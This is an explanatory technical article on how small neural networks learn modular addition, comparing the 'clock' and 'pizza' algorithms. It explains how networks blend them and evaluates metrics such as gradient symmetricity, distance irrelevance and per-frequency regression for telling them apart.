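# Neural networks that blend several known algorithms

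## The clock, the pizza and what it means to blend them

A neural network learns a task from examples, without being told which procedure to follow. For a few simple tasks, researchers have worked out the procedure by studying the trained network's internal numbers. Modular addition is the most studied of these tasks, and the two best-known procedures for it are called the "clock" and the "pizza". Some trained networks closely match one of the two. Others seem to use both, or something in between, and it is far from obvious how to describe such a network or how to check the description.

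### The task and the networks

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, so 8 + 6 gives 2. Experiments use larger values of p, often primes. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses 113 for its main network. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the questions and discarded any network that made mistakes on the rest after training. They then compared how the remaining networks, which all add correctly, do the addition.

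The network is usually a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in today's language models. It starts with an embedding, a learned list of numbers (typically 128 of them) for each possible input. An attention layer then combines the embeddings of a and b, using weights that can depend on a and b. The result goes to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which here has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A last set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

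Attention can also be switched off by always giving a and b the same fixed weight. The attention layer then does little more than add the two embeddings, and the whole network is in effect an MLP. Zhong and colleagues trained a range of networks, varying an "attention rate" from 0 (fixed, uniform attention) to 1 (fully learned attention).

The embeddings are random before training. Afterwards, the p embeddings often lie on a circle when seen along the right pair of directions. The number t sits at angle w_k t, where w_k = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are (cos w_k t, sin w_k t). The whole number k is the frequency. At k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours, as on a clock face. At k = 17 with p = 59, each step from t to t + 1 jumps 17 places round the circle. A single network holds several such circles, each with its own frequency and pair of directions. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained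 151 networks at p = 59 in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, and most of them ended up with three to five circles.

### The clock

Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm by reverse-engineering a transformer with ordinary learned attention. They called it Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later renamed it the clock. At each frequency, it works as follows.

1. Place a and b on the circle, at angles w_k a and w_k b.
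2. Add the angles. The network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the identities cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x+y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Compare the resulting point with the position of every candidate c. This gives the logit cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn around the circle leaves the cosine unchanged. The network then adds the logits from all its frequencies.

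Step 2 is the hardest because it requires products such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b), and weighted sums and ReLUs can't directly multiply one input by another. Learned attention can, because it multiplies a vector that depends on the inputs by a weight that also depends on them. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the weights in each of the four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) varied as a wave of one frequency. In two heads, that wave multiplied embedding waves of the same frequency, which gives the kind of product the identities require. The other two heads mostly made the embeddings larger.

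The final logits fit the description well. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w_k(a+b−c)), at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, accounted for 95% of their variation. Deleting any one of these frequencies from the logits markedly worsened the network's performance, while deleting everything except the five terms improved it.

### The pizza

Fixed attention cannot multiply, yet networks with fixed attention learn modular addition perfectly well. Zhong and colleagues worked out how. These networks start from the same circles, but they average the two points where the clock would add the two angles. The midpoint falls somewhere inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza, and its position follows from two more identities:

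cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x−y)/2) cos((x+y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x−y)/2) sin((x+y)/2)

Put x = w_k a and y = w_k b, halve both lines, and the midpoint is

cos(w_k(a−b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2)).

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum a + b. The factor in front depends only on the difference a − b and sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre.

The direction is still only half the angle that the answer needs, and it flips to the opposite side whenever the factor in front is negative. Doubling the angle fixes both problems, because two opposite directions coincide once doubled. The MLP can do this approximately without multiplying anything. A pair of ReLUs makes an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos t| − |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t for every t. Real networks get a closer approximation by using dozens of neurons.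 Yip and colleagues showed that the neurons' combined output approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the integral's exact value is proportional to cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

Doubling changes the angle and leaves the length alone, so the distance from the centre carries through to the end. The pizza's logit is

|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

which is the clock's logit times an extra factor.

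With p = 12 and k = 1, each unit is worth 30°, so for 8 + 6 the inputs sit at 240° and 180°. The clock adds these to get 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. It gives the answer 2 a logit of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 a logit of 0.87 each, and the opposite number, 8, a logit of −1.

The pizza averages the points (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) to get (−0.75, −0.43). That midpoint lies 0.87 from the centre in the direction 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is 60° again, so the answer is also 2. The logit for 2 is now 0.87, and the logit for each neighbour is 0.75. The candidates rank in the same order as before, and all their logits have shrunk by the same proportion.

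### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

The shrinkage is harmless for 8 + 6. For other pairs it is fatal.

| Sum, with p = 12 and k = 1 | Clock: correct logit | Clock: lead over runner-up | Pizza: correct logit | Pizza: lead over runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The same is true of 1 and 7, and of 3 and 9. These pairs have different sums (10, 8 and 0), but averaging sends them all to the centre, so no later step can tell them apart. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come very close. At p = 59 and k = 1, the logit for two inputs 29 apart is less than 3% of its full size, so a little noise is enough to produce a wrong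 answer.

Using several frequencies fixes this, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues analysed a pizza network whose main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two inputs that are 26 apart almost cancel at frequency 17, where the extra factor is 0.03. The factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so the sum of the three still gives the right answer. When Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings down to a single circle, the network got 32.8% of questions right and failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4% right. A clock network cut down to three circles still scored 100%.

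Clocks need more than one frequency too, for a different reason. At p = 113, a cosine wave of frequency 14 gives 0.998 to a candidate 8 places away from the right answer, and 1 to the right answer itself. A wave of frequency 35 gives that same candidate −0.990, so adding the two waves puts it far below the right answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) models the logits as a sum of such cosines. It proves that if the frequencies are random, a number that grows only as the logarithm of p is very likely enough to keep every wrong answer well below the right one.

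Pizza networks also have a more targeted remedy. Alongside each main circle, Zhong and colleagues found a second circle at twice the frequency, which they called an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency turns a half turn into a full turn, so inputs that were opposite on the main circle land on the same point of the second, and their midpoint lies on the circle. The accompanying pizza contributes −cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c)) to the logits. For opposite inputs, the factor −cos(w_k(a−b)) equals +1, so the right answer gets full support where the main pizza gives none. For inputs close together, the factor is negative and the contribution counts against the right answer, which helps explain why the accompanying pizzas reached only 16.7% accuracy on their own. They mattered little in the finished network, which was still 99.7% accurate without them.

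### Catalogs, and four meanings of "blend"

A catalog is a list of named algorithms, each of which could solve the task by itself. Zhong and colleagues made one for modular addition. It has a row for the clock, which needs multiplication, and a row for the pizza, which needs only absolute values. A third row, "non-circular", covers networks whose embeddings form lines or looping three-dimensional curves. This row is a catch-all, because nobody had worked out what those networks compute. It is also large, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study passed its strict test for circular embeddings. The clock and the pizza have still remained the standard pair. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites them as proof that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, then describes a clock-like mechanism for modular multiplication.

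A network is a blend if describing it requires two or more catalog entries together. People use "blend" and similar words for four different situations.

A network may run different algorithms at different frequencies. It might, for instance, treat frequency 3 as a clock and frequency 17 as a pizza, then add the results:

cos(w_3(a+b−c)) + |cos(w_17(a−b)/2)| cos(w_17(a+b−c)).

Zhong and colleagues raised this possibility when they saw networks change gradually from pizza-like to clock-like as the attention rate increased. They headed the passage "possibly hybrid" and said that such a mixture would be achievable. McCracken and colleagues later credited them with showing clocks and pizzas side by side in one network, a stronger claim than the passage makes. The network examined in detail in the 2023 experiments ran several pizzas in parallel.

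A blend can also sit inside a single frequency. The clock and pizza formulas differ only in the factor that depends on a − b. For the clock that factor is always 1, and for the pizza it is |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. Nothing prevents a network from learning something in between, such as

(1−λ) + λ|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|

for some λ between 0 and 1. Yip and colleagues found a real case of this kind, although the curve is a different one. Most neurons in their pizza networks also respond weakly at a secondary frequency, twice their main one. The effect on the logits has the same form as the accompanying pizza: it props up the score for opposite inputs and so brings the pizza's logits closer to a clock's. Whether to call the result a pizza with a correction, a weak clock added to a pizza, or a third algorithm is partly a matter of what the catalog contains.

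In a deeper network the computation may change from layer to layer. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one, two and three layers at p = 59 and examined the shape that all the input pairs form at each layer. In both kinds of transformer the first layer mostly gave a filled disc, as the pizza's midpoints do, and later layers gave either a disc or a ring. The clock is only one way to produce a ring, so a change from disc to ring does not show that a pizza has turned into a clock. The researchers argue that the clock does not arise naturally at all.

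Finally, a network might use different methods for different inputs. The accompanying pizza comes closest to this, since it helps most on the input pairs where the main pizza fails. But the network does not switch between the two. Both circles contribute on every input, and only the size and sign of their contributions vary with a − b.

For modular addition, the two cases that matter most are mixing algorithms across frequencies and lying between two algorithms within one frequency. Each needs its own test, because a single overall score can easily fail to distinguish them. Suppose one network is the mixture written out above, a clock at frequency 3 plus a pizza at frequency 17, and another uses only frequency 17, with λ = ½. For every pair of inputs, the logit for the correct answer is 1 + |cos(w_17(a−b)/2)| in the first network and half of that in the second. The two networks therefore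 get the same result on any measurement that depends only on the correct logits and not on their overall scale.

The difference shows up in the scores for wrong answers, which contain waves of two frequencies in the mixture and of one in the other network. Detecting a mixture across frequencies requires separating the frequencies and classifying each one, while detecting an intermediate computation requires tracing how the strength of a single frequency changes with a − b. A good fit to one formula does not show whether a computation is intermediate, because the formulas are so similar. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that on synthetic data each accounts for 0.81 of the variation in the other.

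## Scoring a whole network as clock or pizza

The overlap of 0.81 follows from the two formulas. It limits the oldest way of scoring a network, which is to fit each formula to the network's logits and see which fits better. Zhong and colleagues added two more scores, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, to sort large numbers of trained networks without reverse-engineering each one. Each of these scores reduces a whole network to one number. That number is easiest to interpret for ideal networks, which follow the formulas exactly, and for ideal mixtures of them.

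### Fitting the formulas to the logits

A network for p = 59 produces 59³ = 205,379 logits, one for every combination of a, b and c. Fitting the clock formula means multiplying it by the constant that brings it closest to those logits, then measuring the share of their variance that the result reproduces. With one formula and one constant, that share equals the squared correlation between the formula and the logits.

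Take a perfect pizza at a single frequency. Write θ for w_k(a−b) and u for w_k(a+b−c), so that the clock is cos u and the pizza is |cos(θ/2)| cos u. As a, b and c run through all their values, θ and u run evenly round the circle, independently of each other. Over a full circle cos² u averages 1/2, cos²(θ/2) also averages 1/2, and |cos(θ/2)| averages 2/π. Both formulas average zero, which gives:

- variance of the clock: 1/2
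- variance of the pizza: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
- covariance of the two: 2/π × 1/2 = 1/π

The squared correlation is therefore (1/π)² / (1/2 × 1/4) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81. Correlation is symmetric, so the pizza formula explains the same 0.81 of the variance in a perfect clock. This matches the synthetic result in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which used p = 31.

The best-fitting clock replaces the pizza's varying factor with its average, about 0.64. Its logits are too high for nearly opposite inputs and too low for inputs close together, but it still reproduces about four fifths of the variance, so the clock formula scores 0.81 even on a pure pizza network.

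Zhong and colleagues used a slightly different version of the score on model A, their pizza network with circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. They kept one circle at a time and rescaled both the logits and the formula to variance 1 before comparing them. Model A's three circles scored about 75% on the clock formula and 99% on the pizza formula. If the comparison allows no adjustment after the rescaling, a perfect pizza scores 80% on the clock formula, so the overlap between the two formulas is enough to explain the 75%.

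Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so in a network with several frequencies each one's fit counts in proportion to its share of the logits' variance. If ideal pizzas supply a share x of that variance and ideal clocks supply the rest, the clock formula reproduces 1 − 0.19x of the total. A network with three ideal clocks and two ideal pizzas, all on the same scale, would score 95%, the same fit that Nanda and colleagues obtained for their network. The fit to the whole set of logits therefore cannot rule out that mixture, but another measurement from the same network can. For each frequency, Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' output onto the two directions that feed that frequency's logits, and compared each projection with a pure wave in a + b. The wave reproduced between 93% and 98% of each projection, whereas it would reproduce only 81% for an ideal pizza.

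Real pizza networks, however, don't match the ideal pizza algorithm exactly. In a network with fixed attention, which cannot multiply its inputs, Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula only 86%. They traced this to the neurons' secondary frequencies. A good fit to the clock formula describes the network's output but doesn't show how the network produced it.

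A sharper test is to fit one formula and measure how much adding the other improves the fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses this test to check whether networks trained with different learning rules, or ways of turning errors into weight changes, all learned the same algorithm. It fits clock waves to the logits and then adds pizza waves to the fit. On synthetic pizza logits, adding the pizza waves raised the variance explained by 0.19, which is the share left unexplained by the overlap between the two formulas. The increase was at most 0.0012 on the trained networks and 0.001 on pure noise, which is good evidence against a pizza component in the networks' output.

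A poor fit can also be misleading. In the same networks, clock waves explained only 0.42 to 0.68 of the logits' variance under all but one of the learning rules. But under two of these rules, when the researchers fitted the waves to the training questions only, the waves alone gave the correct answer to every held-out question, so the answers did not depend on the unexplained part of the logits. Under the standard rule, that part also differed between random starts, with a correlation of only 0.235, so it is unlikely to be a second algorithm that the networks share.

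### Gradient symmetricity

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the output responds to the two inputs, whereas formula fits use only the output itself. For a question (a, b) and a candidate answer c, the gradient with respect to a's embedding lists how fast the logit for c changes as each coordinate of that embedding changes. The gradient for b is computed the same way. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over many choices of a, b and c. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random choices for each network.

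An ideal pizza network scores exactly 1 because its logits depend on the two embeddings only through their sum, so a small change to a's embedding has the same effect as an identical change to b's. This doesn't depend on absolute values or circles, so any other computation on the sum would also score 1.

For an ideal clock, write the embeddings as (x_a, y_a) and (x_b, y_b), and the candidate's position as (x_c, y_c). The logit is

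(x_a x_b − y_a y_b) x_c + (x_a y_b + y_a x_b) y_c.

Differentiating with respect to x_a and y_a gives (cos w_k(c−b), sin w_k(c−b)), a unit vector at angle w_k(c−b). The gradient for b is a unit vector at angle w_k(c−a). The angle between them is w_k(a−b) for every c, so the ideal clock scores cos(w_k(a−b)). In the p = 12 example, the score is 0.5 for 8 + 6, −0.87 for 10 + 3, and −1 for 8 + 2. The average over all pairs is zero.

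Model A scored 99.37%. Model B, the clock network that Zhong and colleagues studied alongside it, scored 33.36%. Neither model reached its ideal score, though model A came close. Model A's fixed attention made a high score almost inevitable, because almost everything its MLP receives is the sum of the two embeddings. A direct connection also carries b's embedding forward on its own, which probably explains why the score fell 0.63 percentage points short of 100%.

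In a network that mixes clocks and pizzas, each frequency has its own pair of directions in the embedding, so the gradient of the whole logit splits into separate pieces, one per frequency. If the pieces have equal lengths, the overall cosine is the average of the cosines at each frequency. Clocks contribute 0 on average and pizzas contribute 1, so the score is the share of frequencies that are pizzas. For example, one pizza and two clocks give 0.33.

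Three identical circuits that are each one-third symmetric also average 0.33. The average can therefore be the same for a network that uses different algorithms at different frequencies and one that does something intermediate at every frequency.

Even as an estimate of the share, the score relies on the gradients having equal lengths. When a clock and a pizza both have circles of radius 1 and logits on the scale of the formulas, the clock's gradient always has a squared length of 1, while the pizza's varies between 0.25 and 1 depending on the candidate answer. Given these lengths, a network with one pizza among its three frequencies scores about 0.23. A frequency that the network uses more strongly than the others also weighs more in the score.

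### Distance irrelevance

The pizza algorithm's logits shrink when a and b are far apart on the circle. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct logit depends on a−b. The correct logits are arranged in a square table with a row for each value of a−b. The score is the average standard deviation within a row, divided by the standard deviation of the whole table. If a−b completely determines the correct logit, each row is constant and the score is 0. If a−b makes no difference, the rows vary as much as the whole table and the score is close to 1.

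The score is undefined for an ideal clock, because the correct logit is 1 for every question, so both standard deviations are zero and their ratio is 0/0. Even slight variation unrelated to a−b makes the score about 1. An ideal pizza scores 0, and so does an ideal mixture of one pizza and any number of clocks, because the clocks only add the same constant to every correct logit. On noiseless networks, distance irrelevance therefore shows whether there are any pizzas, but not how many.

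In trained networks, the correct logits always vary in ways unrelated to a − b as well. This variation acts as noise in the score, even though the networks are deterministic. In model B, much of it depends on a + b. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the clock maps all questions with the same answer to the same point, and that an imperfect last step then gives some answers higher logits than others.

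The size of this variation matters a great deal. A pizza of unit strength has correct logits |cos(θ/2)|, whose variance is 1/2 − 4/π² ≈ 0.095, a standard deviation of 0.31. If σ is the standard deviation of the unrelated variation, the score is

σ / √(0.095 + σ²).

With σ = 0.1 this is 0.31, and with σ = 0.3 it is 0.70. The algorithm is a pure pizza in both cases.

Zhong and colleagues describe scores from 0 to 0.4 as typical of a pizza and scores from 0.4 to 1 as typical of a clock, but they use 0.6 as the threshold in their plots. A network that scores 0.5 is therefore a clock under the first threshold and a pizza under the second. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses 0.6. By the formula above, a unit pizza passes 0.4 when σ reaches 0.13 and 0.6 when σ reaches 0.23.

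The table gives all the scores for ideal networks with three frequencies. The formula fits leave out the unrelated variation, and the gradient symmetricity scores are calculated with equal gradient lengths. For distance irrelevance, each frequency adds its own variation of size σ, and the calculation treats the pizza factors at different frequencies as uncorrelated, which is nearly true.

| Ideal network | Clock formula fit | Pizza formula fit | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance, σ = 0.1 | Distance irrelevance, σ = 0.3 |
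|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clocks | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two clocks, one pizza | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| One clock, two pizzas | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Three pizzas | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

At σ = 0.1, changing one clock into a pizza cuts distance irrelevance in half, to 0.49, and changing the other two lowers it only to 0.31. At σ = 0.3, even a network with three pizzas stays above both thresholds.

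A more stable way to read the score is to subtract its square from one, which gives roughly the share of the correct logits' variance explained by a−b. That share is about 97% for model A, which scores 0.17, and about 28% for model B, which scores 0.85. The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to 84% and 64%, but nothing in either algorithm is a reason to choose those percentages.

### The attention-rate experiments

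Zhong and colleagues used these two scores to map where clocks and pizzas occur. They set the attention rate α by multiplying each learned attention weight by α and adding 1 − α. One set of one-layer transformers had embeddings of width 128 and an attention rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. In a second set, the width also varied, from 32 to 512. A third set had two, three or four layers. Each run lasted 20,000 passes over the training questions.

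At width 128, networks with low attention rates scored as pizzas and networks with high rates scored as clocks. The change from pizza to clock came at a higher attention rate in wider networks, and the boundary was almost straight when plotted by width and attention rate. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the linear layers and attention. Widening a network gives its linear layers longer vectors to work with, but each attention weight remains a single number, so a wider network needs more attention before multiplication becomes useful. They drew the boundaries by logistic regression, which in its plain form always produces a straight line, so the evidence is how the individual runs fall on either side of it. The pattern held with a different activation function, separate embeddings for the two inputs, and an added equals sign.

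Part of this result follows from the design, because at attention rate 0 the network works almost entirely on the sum of the embeddings, so gradient symmetricity has to be near 1. The score falls as attention grows, which shows that networks treat a and b differently when attention makes that possible. This does not by itself show that they use attention to multiply.

A network with full attention can also score close to the ideal pizza. Zhong and colleagues extrapolated from the moving boundary and trained transformers of width 1,024 with ordinary attention. After several tries, they obtained one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, closer to the ideal pizza on both scores than model A. This was a single network that they had searched for, so it is little evidence of how common such networks are, but it shows that the attention rate cannot be used to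 label a network's algorithm.

The study describes the change from pizza to clock as a sharp transition in one place and as continuous in another. The joint distribution of the scores is more informative about mixtures. Across all the main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1. A mixture with little unrelated variation would break that pattern, because one pizza is enough to lower distance irrelevance while the clocks keep gradient symmetricity well below 1, so such mixtures must have been rare. Mixtures with more unrelated variation would have scores similar to those of clocks, so some could have gone unnoticed.

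These maps also cover only the minority of networks with circular embeddings. To test for circles, Zhong and colleagues took the four directions along which the embeddings vary most, measured how much of the variation along each belonged to a single frequency, and required an average of at least 99.5%. Of the one-layer networks, 34.31% passed, compared with 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Including the networks that failed made the plots noisier.

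One can compute gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance for a network without circles, but the ideal values derived above do not apply to it. Its scores may fall between those of a clock and a pizza even when it is doing something unlike either. The 99.5% threshold is strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had slightly distorted circles.

### Clock-like scores without multiplication

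Both scores respond to a more basic property than the choice between multiplying and averaging. Suppose that a neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, each with its own phase (the point at which the wave starts):

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + ψ) = 2 cos((w_k(a−b) + φ − ψ)/2) cos((w_k(a+b) + φ + ψ)/2).

If φ = ψ, the first factor is the same as the pizza's. Every neuron at that frequency is then weakest at the same value of a−b, and the weakness carries through to the logits. Zhong and colleagues prove in a lemma that this is unavoidable for a neuron that receives only the sum of two circular embeddings, so they define the pizza by its logit pattern instead of by the circuit that produces it.

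If φ and ψ differ, the weak point moves. If the differences φ − ψ are spread evenly round the circle, different neurons are weakest at different values of a−b, so the weak points cancel in the total. The average of |cos((θ + φ − ψ)/2)| over all phase differences is 2/π for every θ. The total is therefore proportional to cos(w_k(a+b−c)), the clock's logit, which the network computes using only ReLUs and weighted sums.

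An MLP can do this if it receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, because it then has separate weights for a and b. Zhong and colleagues trained such networks and found that their distance irrelevance was generally very high. The networks were also less likely to have circular embeddings than MLPs that add the embeddings. One network that did have circles produced a logit pattern similar to a clock's but not the same.

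The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* also take their inputs side by side. They are MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained at p = 31, and under the main learning rules they scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance. Scores can hardly go higher, since even a 31 × 31 table of random numbers would score about 0.976, because its rows vary slightly less than the whole table. The correct logits in these networks essentially do not depend on a−b. Together with the test of adding pizza waves, this is strong evidence that their output is not a pizza's. The study also labels networks that score above 0.6 as clocks, but for these MLPs that label can only refer to the form of the logits.

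Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested both scores on a larger set of one-layer networks, with 703 of each of four kinds: MLPs that add the embeddings, MLPs that concatenate them, transformers with fixed attention, and transformers with learned attention. They computed gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100. The two kinds of MLP scored at opposite extremes. Those that add the embeddings had high symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and those that concatenate them had the reverse. Neither kind has attention, so the difference in their scores cannot reflect a difference between multiplying and averaging. The researchers conclude that the scores "just identify" whether the neurons' two phases differ.

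Transformers with learned attention scored across a wide range between the extremes and overlapped substantially with the fixed-attention ones. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the two are nearly the same. They measured the gap between the two groups by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. It was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, so the first score supports their interpretation better than the second. Learned attention tends to make a network's response to a and b less symmetric, although neither score sorts every network correctly.

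Both scores depend on phases, which also weakens the case for treating them as independent evidence. For cases where the scores conflict, Zhong and colleagues proposed using distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a pizza, and high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. The second rule is sound, since multiplying the inputs makes the gradients asymmetric. But low gradient symmetricity does not show that a network is a clock, because the side-by-side MLPs have asymmetric gradients and do not multiply.

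### Reading an intermediate score

A gradient symmetricity well below 1 means that the network does not use only the sum of the embeddings. A distance irrelevance well below 1 means that the correct logit varies partly with a−b. A network with both properties is neither an ideal clock nor an ideal pizza.

Several kinds of network fit that description. Such a network may run clocks at some frequencies and pizzas at others, or the same computation, intermediate between the two, at every frequency. It may be a transformer whose neurons have moderately different phases for a and b. It may also still be partway through training. Zhong and colleagues followed a network with full attention through training and saw a pizza-like pattern early on that gradually disappeared. If the network's embeddings are not circular, the clock and the pizza may both be poor reference points.

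Model B, the standard example of a clock in this literature, has a gradient symmetricity of 0.33 and a distance irrelevance of 0.85. In the table of ideal networks, two clocks and one pizza with σ = 0.3 score 0.33 and 0.86, so these two scores alone cannot distinguish model B from a blend. But when Zhong and colleagues isolated model B's circles, the correct logit followed a + b on each of them. A pizza's would have followed a − b, so this is evidence against a hidden pizza.

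## Taking the network apart frequency by frequency

A mixture of clocks and pizzas is a claim about individual frequencies, so the direct test is to classify each frequency by itself.

### Isolating one circle

Zhong and colleagues' technique, circle isolation, uses the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the embeddings vary, ordered from most variation to least. Each circle takes up two of them. The researchers kept only the first two components of every embedding, or only the third and fourth, and so on, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. Whatever the network still gets right must come from the one circle they kept.

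Model A, the pizza network, got 32.8% of questions right when cut down to one circle and 91.4% with three. Model B got 100% with three. Model A's accuracy depended on a − b, but model B's did not.

On each of model A's three circles, the pizza formula's fit was about 99% and the clock formula's was about 75%. If the model mixed the two algorithms, at least one circle would fit the clock formula better. Model A therefore runs the same algorithm on all three circles.

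The method has two weak points. The first is that principal components are ordered by size, so if two circles are about equally large, a pair of components may mix them. Selecting by frequency avoids this, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* does so by filtering the waves in the first layer's weights. The second is ReLU. When a neuron receives waves from two circles, its output is generally not the sum of its outputs for each wave alone, so an isolated circle may behave differently from the same circle in the full network.

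How much this matters depends on whether individual neurons are used for several circles. Zhong and colleagues checked the weights of one pizza network, an MLP with two hidden layers that adds the embeddings. Most of its neurons had sizeable weights for only one circle, and 44 neurons were used for the largest circle. The network stayed 100% accurate without the second layer's ReLU, so that ReLU did almost nothing. Its logits are therefore close to a sum of separate pizzas, and taking the network apart by frequency loses little.

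### Ensembling and accompanying pizzas

Zhong and colleagues describe the parallel circles as an ensemble, a set of imperfect solvers whose scores the network adds. An ensemble is not necessarily a blend of algorithms, because its members may all use the pizza algorithm, as in model A.

The accompanying pizzas are more specialised members, because each adds to the logits at frequency k from a circle at 2k. On that faster circle, the midpoint of the two inputs is

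cos(w_k(a−b)) × (cos(w_k(a+b)), sin(w_k(a+b))).

This midpoint already has the full angle w_k(a+b), so the network doesn't need to double it. It only has to compare the midpoint with each candidate c and reverse the sign.

With p = 12 and k = 1, each unit is 60° on the faster circle. The inputs 8 and 2, which are opposite each other on the main circle, both sit at 120° on the faster one. Reversing the sign favours the candidate opposite 120° on the main circle, which is 10, at 300°. This is the correct answer to 8 + 2. The same rule fails for 8 + 6. The midpoint of the inputs on the faster circle lies in the direction of 60°, so the reversed sign favours 8, while the correct answer, 2, gets −0.5.

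When Zhong and colleagues isolated model A's three accompanying circles, the formula explained 97% to 98% of the variance in the resulting logits.

It is less clear how much these circles matter to the finished network. Model A was still 99.7% accurate without them, but only 91.4% accurate with just the first six components, which hold the main circles. Keeping the three main circles and the three accompanying ones gave 100%. The study does not explain the gap between 99.7% and 91.4%. One possible reason is that smaller components of the embedding, which remained when only the accompanying circles were removed, compensated for most of the loss.

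Accompanying pizzas may matter more early in training. In a network with fixed attention, after 600 passes over the data, removing a circle of this kind lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form early and compensate for the main circles' weaknesses, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, later makes them less important. The figures fit this conjecture, but two snapshots are weak evidence for a claim about how training proceeds.

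A strong accompanying pizza can also disguise the main one. Adding it at 0.42 times the main pizza's strength changes the factor in front of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) to

|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| − 0.42 cos(w_k(a−b)).

The pizza algorithm's own factor ranges from 0 to 1, but this one stays between 0.42 and 0.72. The clock formula would explain 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, even though the circuit only averages its inputs. The secondary frequencies that Yip and colleagues found inside individual neurons have the same effect.

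### Separate weights for each frequency

A regression can classify frequencies from the logits alone, without altering the network. It gives each frequency its own amount of clock and its own amount of pizza:

logit(a, b, c) = Σ_k [α_k + β_k |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|] cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

The procedure has three steps.

1. Find the frequencies that the network uses, from the waves in its logits.
2. Choose the weights α_k and β_k that minimise the squared error over all p³ logits.
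3. Compare the pizza share, β_k/(α_k + β_k), across frequencies. It is 0 for a clock and 1 for a pizza.

If some shares are near 0 and others near 1, the network's output matches different algorithms at different frequencies. If every share is near the same middle value, the output is intermediate between the algorithms at every frequency.

Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the regression splits into a separate straight-line fit for each frequency. For each value of a − b, one measures the strength of the wave cos(w_k(a+b−c)) in the logits and plots it against |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. The line's intercept is α_k and its slope is β_k.

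Two synthetic networks with p = 59 and frequencies 3, 17 and 44 show what analyzing each frequency separately adds. The mixed network has clocks at 3 and 44 and a pizza at 17, all of unit strength. The uniform network has 0.42 of a clock and 0.58 of a pizza at every frequency. The value 0.58 makes the correct logits of the two networks vary with a − b by almost the same amount, since 3 × 0.58² is about 1.

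In the table, the formula fits leave out unrelated variation. For distance irrelevance, each frequency adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Measurement | Mixed network | Uniform network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Clock formula fit | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pizza formula fit | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| α and β at frequency 3 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.42 and 0.58 |
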